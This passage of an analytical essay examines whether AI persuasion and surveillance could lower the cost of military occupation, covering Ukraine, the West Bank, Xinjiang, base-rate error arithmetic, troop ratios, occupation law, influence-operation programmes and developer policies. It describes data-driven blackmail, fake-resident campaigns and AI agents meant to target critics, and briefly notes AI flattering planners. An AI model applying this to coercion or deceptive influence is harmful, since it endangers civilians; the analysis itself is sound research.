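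Passport rules put pressure on everyone in the occupied regions, not only on the suspects that filtration is meant to find. A Russian decree of April 2023 classed residents of four occupied regions as foreigners if they had not taken Russian citizenship by July 2024. Another decree, in March 2025, required Ukrainians without legal status to obtain it or leave by 10 September. UN monitors have reported that residents without Russian passports had trouble getting medical care and pensions. The Russian government regards these regions as part of Russia and presents citizenship as a right it is extending to their residents.

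That month Russia's interior minister put the number of new passports at about 3.5 million. Roughly as many people still live under occupation, by Ukrainian figures, though some of the new passport holders have probably left or died. Even if the minister's figure is greatly exaggerated, no persuasion campaign has come close to this result. Russia used clerks and deadlines to achieve it and did not need AI. The passports also bring residents into state databases and expose men to conscription.

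But a passport is poor evidence of loyalty, since a diabetic who needs insulin will apply for one whatever they think of Russia. An occupier that treats the total number of passports as a measure of support makes the mistake Kuran described.

### Intercepted calls in the West Bank

The closest case to AI-assisted control under occupation comes from the West Bank, which the UN and most governments consider occupied, though Israel disputes the term. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* described a language model that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The training data contained about 100 billion words of Arabic. It was unclear at the time whether the army had begun using the model.

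The model was meant to answer questions about individuals. Ori Goshen runs an Israeli AI company whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He said an officer could ask such a model whether two people had ever met, instead of searching several databases. Everyday calls had no intelligence value but helped teach the model spoken Arabic, which is scarce on the internet.

The army already used smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and find people who expressed anger at the occupation. Commanders who knew no Arabic could therefore choose suspects themselves. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that this had deepened control and considerably increased arrests. The sources are anonymous, and the increase in arrests shows only that the army could act on more of its data. There are no figures on whether attacks fell or Palestinians changed their behaviour.

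Former soldiers from the unit gave testimony more than a decade ago that more directly supports the argument about threats. They said they had monitored civilians with no link to armed groups to find material for blackmail, such as debts, a relative's serious illness or a person's sexual orientation. This material was useful because it showed what a particular person could not bear to lose. It would not have improved an argument for Israeli rule, and no language model was involved.

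The Israeli army declined to answer specific questions. It said that any use of such tools involved a rigorous process, led by professionals, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

### Can machines replace tips?

Surveillance can supply some of the information that informers do without asking anyone to risk reprisal, which was the most important obstacle in the earlier model of informing. Phone records, for example, can show that two men met every Tuesday, even if the resistance shoots neighbours who inform.

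Surveillance is better at mapping contacts between people than at locating objects or explaining motives. Tips in Afghanistan often concerned roadside bombs and hidden weapons. A buried bomb may leave no trace in any database, but a farmer who saw someone bury it knows where it is. Surveillance may also show that a man visits a fighter every Tuesday without showing that he is the fighter's doctor.

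Personal data can replace informers, but an occupying army can also use it to blackmail people into informing, which complicates any comparison between the two. Someone who informs to keep a secret has a reason to say whatever will satisfy their handler, including false accusations. Armies don't publish how often this happens.

Digital surveillance might also cause less resentment than informers. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy. However, *Public Response to Escalating Digital Control in China* (2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 people in which support for surveillance fell when people knew that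 the state used it for monitoring and repression. People under occupation will usually already know that surveillance is used this way.

People can also go offline simply by leaving their phones at home. In Xu's study, the gap in arrests between counties with and without the pilot cameras had closed by 2017. The police may have already arrested most of the activists, or the activists may have learned to hide, but Xu could not test either explanation.

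Authorities in Xinjiang treated it as suspicious when someone dropped out of the surveillance data. The IJOP alerted officials when a phone, identity card or vehicle went "off-grid", and they then had to find out why. For identity cards, the app's list of reasons included being in hospital, being away at school and "whereabouts unclear". This works only where nearly everyone is normally connected. In the Crimean town where mobile service was cut to eight hours a day, every phone went off-grid every night, so a disconnected phone would not have stood out.

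### A million people, one percent in the resistance

Even an accurate system makes many mistakes when it searches a whole population for a small group. Suppose 10,000 people out of a million belong to the resistance, and a system correctly classifies 95 percent of members and 95 percent of non-members. It flags 9,500 members and misses 500. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 non-members. Only about 16 percent of the 59,000 people it flags are members.

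The general formula is

share of flagged people who are members = r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of the population in the resistance. If officials punish everyone the system flags and nobody else, h and f mean the same as before.

| Share in the resistance | System right about each group | Members flagged | Others flagged | Members as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
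| 1% | 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

Better AI could improve these results considerably, and so could a second check. If another system with the same accuracy reviewed the 59,000 people and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 11,500 of them, and 78 percent of those would be members. But two systems that use the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes, so both may flag the doctor.

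It also matters whether an error rate refers to the people a system flags or to the whole population. +972 Magazine had earlier reported that Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to list suspected militants in Gaza for bombing, had an error rate of 10 percent. This probably means that one in ten people on the list should not have been there. If a system were instead wrong about 10 percent of the invented population of a million, fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged would be members.

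Police in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, carried out a real search of about this size. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023), they searched 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018 for matches with a list of about 50,000 files. They found matches on roughly 1,400 phones, and about 4 percent of those, or 56, held files that called for violence. The true number could be higher, because 48 percent of those phones had files that Human Rights Watch couldn't identify.

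The software looked for exact copies of listed files, so it probably made few technical mistakes. The mistakes were made by the police when they wrote the list, and 57 percent of the thousand or so different files that matched were common religious material, including readings of the Koran. A more capable model would not have helped, because it would have found the same recordings more reliably. Human Rights Watch also published an analysis (republished by IFEX, a free-expression network) of a leaked list of detainees from Aksu, another part of Xinjiang. It found that the vast majority of those the IJOP had flagged were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

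### When an occupier accepts the errors

A ruthless occupier may not care that 84 percent of the people it flags are innocent. The threat formula partly supports that attitude, because a system that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be a powerful deterrent. In the first row of the table, a member of the resistance has a 95 percent chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 5 percent chance, so joining raises the risk by 90 percentage points.

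Detaining innocent people hurts the occupier by alienating their families and neighbours. If each of the 49,500 innocent detainees has four close relatives, and no two families overlap, their detention affects another 198,000 people. Afghans whom foreign troops had harmed supported those troops less, and relatives who feel the same way are unlikely to offer tips. If about one in twenty of these relatives joined the resistance, they would replace all 9,500 members it had lost. Nobody knows the real proportion, which would depend on whether the resistance could protect new recruits and how likely the relatives thought they were to be caught.

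In theory, surveillance could either discourage or encourage dissent. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) models technology that helps opponents mobilize and helps governments repress them in advance, and suggests that it may strengthen authoritarian control overall. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, argues that surveillance can create a climate of fear because people expect a better-informed government to repress more. But surveillance can also help citizens coordinate when they have access to public information. Mass arrests might provide some of that information, since everyone in a town can see how many households have had someone arrested.

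Some authorities have accepted the errors. In Xinjiang, leaked instructions required officials to detain people they could not clear of suspicion, and police in some southern villages reportedly had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of adults. In the West Bank, intelligence sources said that the scale of arrests mattered more than the accuracy of the models. A vague suspicion was often enough to hold someone without trial for six months, with the option to renew, and one source described a commander who simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

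An arrest quota like that weakens the threat it is meant to enforce. If the army has to arrest 100 people whether or not 100 people have done anything, a resident who stays at home is only slightly safer than one who helps the fighters. China could tolerate this in Xinjiang because it had enough officials and camps to hold even people who weren't dangerous, and the Uyghurs had no army nearby to join. An occupier with few troops and an active resistance would take a much bigger risk with the same error rate.

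## Manpower, cost and stronger AI

Even if AI persuades hardly anyone, it could make an occupation cheaper by doing work that soldiers, interpreters and clerks do now. Any saving would depend on how many people an occupation needs to run it and how they spend their time.

### Twenty soldiers per thousand inhabitants

An occupier has to guard and watch the whole population, so Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, compared the size of past forces with the number of inhabitants rather than the number of guerrillas. His force sizes include both soldiers and police.

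| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 20 |

Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, credits Quinlivan with the rule that success takes 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. But Quinlivan himself described the cases as "suggestive rather than definitive" and treated a large enough force as necessary but not sufficient for success. The US Army adopted the ratio in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual, but by 2014 American doctrine no longer contained such a benchmark.

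The rule predicts outcomes poorly. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it on data covering 173 insurgencies since the First World War and, according to Woodford, found no support for a threshold of 20. Forces with more troops per inhabitant in the area of fighting did succeed more often, but going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants raised the estimated chance of success by less than 15 percent, an average of less than 4 percent for each doubling.

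The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, found a larger effect across 41 cases. Success was 50 to 60 percent likely with 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, and more than 75 percent likely with over 40. However, its analysts first re-scored the outcomes of several cases. An earlier model for the US Army left out troops per inhabitant because it had no significant correlation with who won. Governments probably send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would hide some of the benefit of extra troops.

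If the weak results are right, AI is more likely to make an occupation cheaper than to make it succeed. Suppose AI let each soldier do the work of two. On Friedman's figures, a full-sized force would be only slightly more likely to win, but a force half the size would do about as well as before.

A smaller force is also easier to sustain, because soldiers need time at home to rest and retrain. If an army keeps a fraction f of its units deployed on tours of t months, each unit gets

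t × (1 − f) / f

months between tours. With a third of the army deployed for six months at a time, that is 12 months. With a fifth deployed, it is 24. Quinlivan estimated that keeping even 10 troops per 1,000 in a single city of a million people could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

Genuine acceptance of the occupation would save far more manpower than any machine. A country of five million would need 100,000 soldiers and police at Malaya's ratio but only 11,000 at occupied Germany's. An AI that could make a population like Malaya's as accepting as Germany's would be extremely valuable to an occupier. But Germans had just lost a total war and many feared the Soviet Union, and messaging created neither condition.

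### Desk work and patrols

There appears to be no study of how many fewer soldiers an occupier would need if it used AI. The judgements in this table are inferred from what AI systems can do and from what went wrong in earlier campaigns.

| Task | How much AI relieves now | What still needs people or machines on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Most of it | Rare dialects, and talks where a mistake could get someone killed |
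| Cultural knowledge | Some | Learning who has influence in a particular village |
| Message approval | Some | Finding out what happened, and taking responsibility |
| Analysis of reports | Most of it | Acting on the results |
| Administration | Most of the paperwork | Repairs, deliveries and enforcement |
| Protection and patrols | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Translation is probably the clearest gain. Interpreters are scarce, expensive and easy for a resistance to threaten, and the Israeli army already uses AI to transcribe and translate Palestinian calls. A language model would also catch cultural mistakes like the Koran leaflets, but it couldn't learn from its training data who really leads a particular village.

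If headquarters has to approve every message, a rumour can easily spread before it responds. AI can draft a reply and check it against policy within seconds. But if villagers say that an air strike killed a family, somebody still has to go and look, and an officer still has to take responsibility for the statement. An occupier could let the AI publish without approval, but it would risk issuing a confident denial that photographs soon disprove.

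How much AI helps with analysis depends on the volume of material, which differs greatly between sources. The 97,006 Afghan intelligence reports that Wright and colleagues studied come to about 30 a day for the whole country, which a small office could read without AI. AI would help more with intercepted calls, because no army has enough linguists to listen to all of them. Better analysis can also increase the demand for soldiers. If a system doubles the number of houses flagged as suspicious, twice as many patrols have to search them, and false alarms take as long to search as real finds.

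AI could let an occupier process permits and ration cards with fewer local clerks. The occupier would then depend less on people whom the resistance can kill or recruit. It would also lose some of its hold on the population, because fewer families would depend on its wages.

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 soldiers and police in the invented country do desk work of these kinds, and AI can do 80 percent of that work. The force shrinks by 8,000, from 20 per 1,000 inhabitants to 18.4. In general, the reduction is the share of the force that does a task multiplied by the share of that task AI can do. Even AI that did all the desk work could not shrink this force by more than 10 percent, because the other 90,000 people guard, patrol or supply those who do.

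Quinlivan similarly writes that human specialists in psychological operations and civil affairs did critical work in recent peace operations, but that infantry still had to make up most of the force. Drones can watch a road and fire on it, but they cannot question a driver, search a cellar or guard an informer's house all night. In Vietnam, bombing without soldiers on the ground strengthened the insurgents.

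Much stronger AI could change the cost of occupation most by doing the work of soldiers. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists autonomous weapon swarms among the tools autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. If machines could patrol a town and arrest people, an occupier could hold it with few soldiers and without persuading anyone. But residents might not trust a machine to protect them, and the resistance could attack machines without the reprisals that killing a soldier often brings.

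Recruiting police from the population is an older way to save soldiers. In Malaya, police and special constables made up nearly two thirds of the full-time force of about 111,000. An AI that helped an occupier recruit willing residents could therefore save more troops than one that translated for its soldiers. The British petition trials give this idea some support, since the AI there mainly got sympathizers to act. But that result may not carry over to police recruitment, because signing a petition takes a minute and a police recruit has to live among neighbours who know what he does.

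### Could AI become far more persuasive than people?

So far the comparison has assumed that AI persuades about as well as it does today. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gave early reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive. An AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It doesn't tire, it can contact the same person as often as useful, and it can adjust its approach based on what worked on others. The paper also gave reasons for doubt. An AI has no body or first-hand experience, and people may distrust one that belongs to a government they distrust.

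Researchers have since tested only some of these predictions. Choosing among many drafts helped in the British trials, but only by 2.3 points out of 100. Those trials tested arguments between strangers. An AI might also gain influence by earning trust over months or by controlling what people can see, but there is much less evidence on these.

#### Better arguments

AI is already more persuasive in text than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 275 people, including world champion debaters, and none matched the AI. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. AI persuasion is therefore not limited to human skill levels and could improve further.

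Some evidence suggests that the improvement will continue. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models were more persuasive, and their advantage grew when they had three rounds to adapt. The most persuasive, DeepSeek-R1, moved its listener by 1.27 points on a seven-point scale. However, the listener was a small AI model, which may be swayed by arguments that a person would resist.

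Results with people look less dramatic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but with only three to five results for each family, it could easily have missed one. If the gain from scale in the large British trials continued, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add about 5 points. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the same trials as evidence that prompting and specialized training matter far more than size. If that is right, a state that wanted a persuasive AI would do better to train one for persuasion than to wait for a bigger model.

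AI seems to have been more persuasive than the experts mainly because it could send more claims, but people's reading speed may limit that advantage. A much stronger AI might find better claims rather than send more of them, but nobody has shown how much more persuasive that would make it.

In the invented contested district, a conversation would have to raise the benefit everyone sees in informing by about 1.4 standard deviations to produce as many informers as halving the risk of reprisal. This means moving opinions by roughly 37 points on the scale from the trials. The shift is three times the effect of the British campaign chatbot when people did not know its motive, and six times its effect when they did.

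#### Trust earned over time

A person may believe an adviser who has been right for a year even when the argument is weak. Burtell and Woodside point to Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had reached 660 million users by 2020. According to its makers, a session averaged 23 exchanges, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Amodei's list of tools includes propaganda that an AI personalizes to someone over years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes his warning that AI companies could "brainwash their massive consumer user base". Amodei knows the technology well, but he gives no measurement of the effect.

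*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to one. In the first trials, AI persuaders succeeded 82 percent of the time when they argued for a true answer and 60 percent when they argued for a false one. In the final trials the rates were 81 and 78 percent, so arguing for the true answer gave them little advantage. Human persuaders' success with false answers fell from 43 to 33 percent. But people began the final AI trials with an average confidence of 47 percent in their own answers instead of 90, so they may simply have been easier to sway.

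A further difficulty under occupation is that an assistant's accuracy on everyday matters shows that it is useful but not that it is honest about politics. Suppose residents think there is a 10 percent chance that the occupier's assistant is honest about politics, and it then gives the correct water supply times 100 days in a row. A careful resident should still put the chance at 10 percent, because a dishonest assistant would also tell the truth about water. Real people are less careful, and many would probably come to rely on the assistant and become less wary of it. How far they would do so when it belongs to a foreign army is unknown, and this is probably the most important open question about stronger AI.

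A speaker's power to intimidate also matters. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the same words work differently from a large, frightening man than from a child or an AI. In an occupation, a soldier may get his way with a poor argument because he has a rifle.

#### Control of what people can see

An AI that summarizes the news, answers every question and ranks every search result can mislead people by leaving things out, even if it is not a brilliant persuader. Burtell and Woodside worry that people's beliefs could come to depend on the small group that runs such systems. An occupier gets most of this power by blocking the alternatives, as Russia is trying to do in occupied Ukraine. AI would make the control more thorough because it could rewrite each article as someone opened it, whereas a censor can usually only remove it.

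Even with stronger AI, residents would still see the checkpoint at the end of their street. The AI would not be much more persuasive unless people came to trust it over what they saw and what their relatives told them.

### Implications for coercive states

AI persuasion would probably supplement force rather than replace it. Nobody has compared occupations with and without AI persuasion, so this is an inference from how little of an occupier's manpower goes into messaging and from cases like Garmser, where the radio mast stood inside a military outpost.

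*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, however, found that armies fighting abroad needed fewer troops per inhabitant when they tried to win hearts and minds than when they relied on coercion. If the strategy caused the difference, a better way of winning people over could replace some soldiers. But armies may have chosen the gentler strategy in places that were already easier to hold. Winning hearts and minds also usually involves aid and restraint, which a chatbot can't supply.

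A state would probably also benefit more from these systems at home than in a conquered country. The same study found that campaigns abroad needed more troops per inhabitant than domestic ones. At home, a government usually controls the schools and police already, and its informants seldom need to fear an armed enemy. Many citizens also regard it as their own government, even if they dislike it. This comparison is also an inference, because no one has tested the same system on both populations.

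Annexation is the main reason to doubt that the distinction between conquered and domestic populations will last. Russia has given residents of occupied Ukraine its passports and put their three-year-olds into patriotic classes. Those children will be adults in 15 years, and by then an AI tutor could have talked to them every day of their schooling. If an occupier can hold territory for a generation, the conquered population may come to resemble a domestic one. The occupier would still need soldiers there until then, and some nationalist movements have survived much longer occupations.

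Leaders might also start a war because they overestimate AI persuasion. Suppose a government values a territory at 100 but expects to spend 60 on conquering it and 60 on occupying it, so it doesn't invade. If its advisers claim that AI will halve the cost of occupation, the expected total falls to 90 and the war looks worthwhile. If AI saves only 10 percent of that cost, the total is 114, which the government discovers only after invading. The claim would be easy to believe, because AI persuades people well in peacetime trials and because frightened residents tell an occupier's chatbot what they think the occupier wants to hear.

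No known war has begun this way, so the danger is speculative. The nearest precedent is Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that stabilizing the country would take "several hundred thousand" troops. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called that estimate "wildly off the mark". At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, Iraq, with about 25 million people, would have needed 500,000.

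The precedent also supports an objection, because Wolfowitz was overconfident without AI. Leaders who want a war can usually find a reason to think it will take few troops and little money, and a persuasion system may only replace some other reason. AI could even make them more cautious, since strategic advice is also on Amodei's list and a good adviser would warn them if they were underestimating what the war would take. But Shinseki gave the American government such a warning, and it invaded with a much smaller force than he said the occupation would need.

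## The law of occupation and the rules of AI developers

Two sets of rules could limit how an occupier uses AI persuasion. The treaties on occupation bind states but long predate chatbots. AI companies also set terms of use for their products, but these terms bind only their customers.

### What the treaties forbid

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to restore public order and safety, and to respect the country's existing laws unless it absolutely cannot. Article 44 forbids it to force residents to give information about the opposing army or its defences. Article 45 forbids it to make them swear allegiance.

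Most of the rules in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 cover "protected persons", broadly people in the hands of an occupier or warring state of which they are not nationals. Under Article 27, an occupier must respect their honour, family rights, customs and religious convictions, protect them from threats, and not treat them worse for their political opinions. It may still take the security measures that the war makes necessary. Article 31 bans physical and moral coercion, particularly to obtain information. Article 51 bans forcing protected persons into the occupier's armed or auxiliary forces, and any "pressure or propaganda" meant to get them to volunteer.

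Article 31 is broader than the Hague rule on information because it covers coercion for any purpose, including coercion to get information about a resistance movement that isn't part of a regular army. Lawyers have long read it as also covering indirect pressure, such as a threat to take away someone's ration card. But an occupier may use force to carry out measures that the Convention allows, such as interning a person who is a serious security threat.

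| What the occupier wants | What it may generally do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Announce and enforce security rules | Impose measures the war does not require |
| No help to the resistance | Argue against helping, and prosecute people who help | Punish families or villages collectively |
| Informing | Ask for tips, and probably pay for them | Use force or threats to get them |
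| Service in its institutions | Recruit civilian staff | Use propaganda to recruit for its armed or auxiliary forces |
| Acceptance | Argue that its rule is good | Demand an oath of allegiance |

Of these articles, only Article 51 specifically restricts propaganda, and it rules out some of the local recruitment that could reduce the number of foreign soldiers an occupier needs. An occupier may advertise for clerks and water engineers, but not for a militia to hunt guerrillas, even if the advertisement is true and every recruit is willing. The rule for ordinary police is less clear and probably depends on whether they take part in the fighting.

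Under Article 47 of the Convention, an occupier can't avoid these rules by annexing the territory. The ICRC's updated 2025 commentary on the Convention counts forcing residents to take the occupier's nationality as coercion.

### An open campaign

None of these articles prohibits an occupier from running a chatbot under its own name that praises its administration. Article 27 protects religious convictions, but it does not prohibit arguing against people's political opinions. *Foghorns of war* (Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, 2023) distinguishes information operations that comply with the law of armed conflict from those that violate it, so the law does not ban all such operations. Exaggerating how quickly the water supply will return is probably lawful, but telling people that a mined road is safe would violate the duty to treat them humanely.

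Making the chatbot compulsory would be much harder to defend. If residents had to listen to its political arguments before collecting a pension, the occupier would have to explain why security required this. The occupier could more easily justify requiring an app that only announces curfews.

The ICRC also takes a stricter view on children. Under its updated commentary, according to The Public's *Protection of children under occupation*, an occupier may not "re-educate" a child to adopt its own identity or subject the child to a propaganda system. On that reading, Russia's patriotic lessons in occupied Ukraine are unlawful, and so is an AI tutor that teaches the same material. Lawyers give the commentary a lot of weight, but it is an interpretation of the treaty, and states can dispute it.

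### Fake residents

The treaties contain much less about an occupier that invents local residents to praise it. The Hague Regulations permit ruses of war, and *Cognitive warfare* (Devidal, 2026) states that using AI or psychological methods to deceive the enemy is not prohibited if the use otherwise complies with the law of armed conflict. But permission to mislead an enemy army about the date of an attack does not obviously extend to misleading civilians under occupation about what their neighbours think.

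The lack of a clear permission may not matter, because states generally claim the right to do whatever no rule forbids. Lawyers call this the Lotus principle, after a 1927 case between France and Turkey. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* applies it to operations in cyberspace. An operation counts as an attack only if it can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Anything less, which would include most fake comments, is limited only where a specific rule covers it.

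Occupation narrows this gap, because the Geneva Convention has many specific rules protecting people under occupation. An occupier would breach Article 27 if it used a fake resident to threaten a critic, and Article 51 if it used one to recruit for a militia. Using a fake resident merely to say that life has improved does not seem to breach either article.

Human rights law may cover what the law of occupation does not. Kapogianni argues that it binds occupiers alongside the law of war, partly because most human rights treaties apply wherever a state has effective control. Those treaties may also be part of the local law that Article 43 requires an occupier to respect. Devidal mentions the rights to privacy, self-determination and freedom of thought. A secret campaign that simulates public opinion arguably interferes with people's freedom to form their own opinions, but so does much ordinary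 propaganda, and no court appears to have ruled on fake accounts under occupation. Some occupiers also deny that human rights treaties bind them in occupied territory. Israel has long argued that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not bind it in the West Bank, although the International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2004.

### A threat built on personal data

In the third case, the occupier's system writes to a woman whose son needs hospital treatment, telling her that the army will cancel his travel permit unless she says who is hiding weapons in her street. This is coercion to obtain information and violates Article 31, whether an officer or a language model wrote the message. Cancelling the permit would also punish the son for something he didn't do, which Article 33 forbids. Under Article 29, the occupier is responsible for how its agents treat people, including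 any contractor it hires to run the system. Former Israeli soldiers have described blackmailing Palestinians, and if their accounts are accurate, that was coercion of this kind.

The occupier could lawfully send the same woman a message saying that anyone who hides weapons will stand trial, provided the trial would be lawful. This message also threatens her, but only with a lawful penalty for her own conduct.

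The law is less clear about the personal data behind the threat. None of the articles discussed here mentions data, and an occupier will call its collection of phone records a security measure under Article 27. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* describes the Red Cross's attempt to update the old rules in its 2025 commentary. The commentary treats data as property, which an occupier may not destroy unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Just Security finds this reasonable but premature, because the commentary offers little evidence that states agree. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of cyber law, questioned treating data as property.

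Even if the Red Cross is right, the rule would give the woman little protection, because an occupier builds a profile by copying data, which leaves the original intact. The commentary says it is unclear whether copying data could count as pillage. It also says that an occupier's collection of biometric data from internees must be proportionate and secure, but she is not an internee. Her best argument would be that collecting everyone's data fails Article 27's requirement that it be "necessary", or that it violates her right to privacy.

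The law is therefore clearest about threats, which probably influence behaviour more than the other two methods. But this clarity helps residents only if the occupier expects to face consequences for breaking the law.

### What states have sought, built and used

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) quotes a list of technology that the US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hoped to buy within five to seven years. SOCOM wanted AI agents that could collect and analyse online posts, respond with messages that served its objectives, and "suppress dissenting arguments". If people tried to discredit its messages, the system should examine their profiles and networks and write messages aimed at them individually. SOCOM also wanted deepfakes, and simulations of entire societies on which planners could test a campaign before launching it.

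A SOCOM spokesman told The Intercept that people would oversee any such system and that these operations do not target the American public. The second assurance would not cover civilians in a country that American forces occupied.

The list shows what SOCOM wanted, but not whether it bought any of it. In November 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition*, from JSOU, the university that trains American special operations forces, was still urging those forces to build AI-driven sentiment analysis and deepfake counter-messaging into their doctrine. This suggests that such tools were not yet routine.

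The known American campaigns predate this request. In 2022, researchers exposed a network of fake news accounts that US Central Command had secretly operated on Twitter and Facebook. The network had attracted little attention on those platforms. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had also run a covert campaign to undermine confidence in a Chinese Covid vaccine.

Emerson Brooking of DFRLab, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept in 2025 that AI makes these campaigns "stupider, not more effective". He worries that planners who know little about a country will rely on an AI that tells them what they want to hear. Models have improved a lot since then, but a simulated society could still mislead an occupier. If residents hide their opinions out of fear, a simulation based on their posts will leave those opinions out.

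The Chinese evidence comes from a company's description of its own work. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, presents a leaked archive about GoLaxy, the Chinese company that wanted its posts to seem authentic. The Record reports that the archive is 399 pages long and that Benson was "very skeptical" when he first saw it. An institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Direct government control of GoLaxy has not been publicly confirmed, but researchers say the documents indicate that the company worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

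Lawfare describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas that are hard to expose. The documents link it to campaigns around Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro* reports that the system tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in the Hong Kong case. This tracking, two years before ChatGPT appeared, sounds more like surveillance than persuasion. In Taiwan, the candidate Beijing most opposed won the presidency, although he might have won by more without the campaign.

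| | US Special Operations Command | GoLaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Sought | Agents that answer posts, target critics and simulate societies | Influence over opinion in Hong Kong and Taiwan |
| Built | No public evidence of a finished system | A working system, by the company's own account |
| Used | Earlier covert campaigns, before this request | Reportedly used in Hong Kong and Taiwan |
| Measured effect on opinion | None for the system; an earlier network drew little attention | None |

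Neither programme provides evidence about an occupied population, but companies like GoLaxy show why rules for AI developers may have little influence in China. A firm that makes money from censorship, surveillance or propaganda is unlikely to forbid it. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), private firms in China have become part of the state's system for all three because the Communist Party wanted technology that its own institutions could not provide.

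### Bans on influence operations and terms for armies

Leading American developers forbid using their models for this kind of persuasion, at least in their general terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban using its products to manipulate or deceive people, and require its approval for national security or intelligence work. Anthropic also bans influence operations. In 2024 it allowed some government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but still banned them from using the models for disinformation campaigns.

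Fake residents would clearly break such rules. An occupier's openly labelled chatbot is harder to judge. OpenAI also bans political campaigning and lobbying, but a military administration that explains its own policies might not be doing either.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes catch violations, because it can see what customers ask for. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators had used its tools for covert campaigns, none of which had been particularly successful.

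AI companies have become more willing to work with armed forces. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither exception would stop an army from persuading or monitoring foreign civilians. A contract that permits every lawful use allows anything the law doesn't prohibit, which might include the AI personas posing as neighbours that a company's public terms forbid.

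### Limits on how persuasive a model may be

Some developers also assess how dangerous a model's abilities are before they release it. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. An occupation seems to be such a situation. But the threshold is a matter of judgement, with no set number, so outsiders can't easily tell whether moving opinions by 10 points in a British trial would count as "substantial".

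In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the potentially catastrophic risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, where it had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium in 2024. It said it would instead address persuasion through usage rules, investigations of misuse, and the instructions that govern its models' behaviour. There is a reasonable case for this, because the harm from persuasion depends on how people use it, and tests before release can't reveal much about that. But usage rules protect people only while OpenAI can see and control how its models are used.

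The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes the same position as Google DeepMind. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army's persuasion system would therefore fall outside the Act, though the company that made the underlying model could still have duties under it.

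The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that total is

C = 6 × N × D

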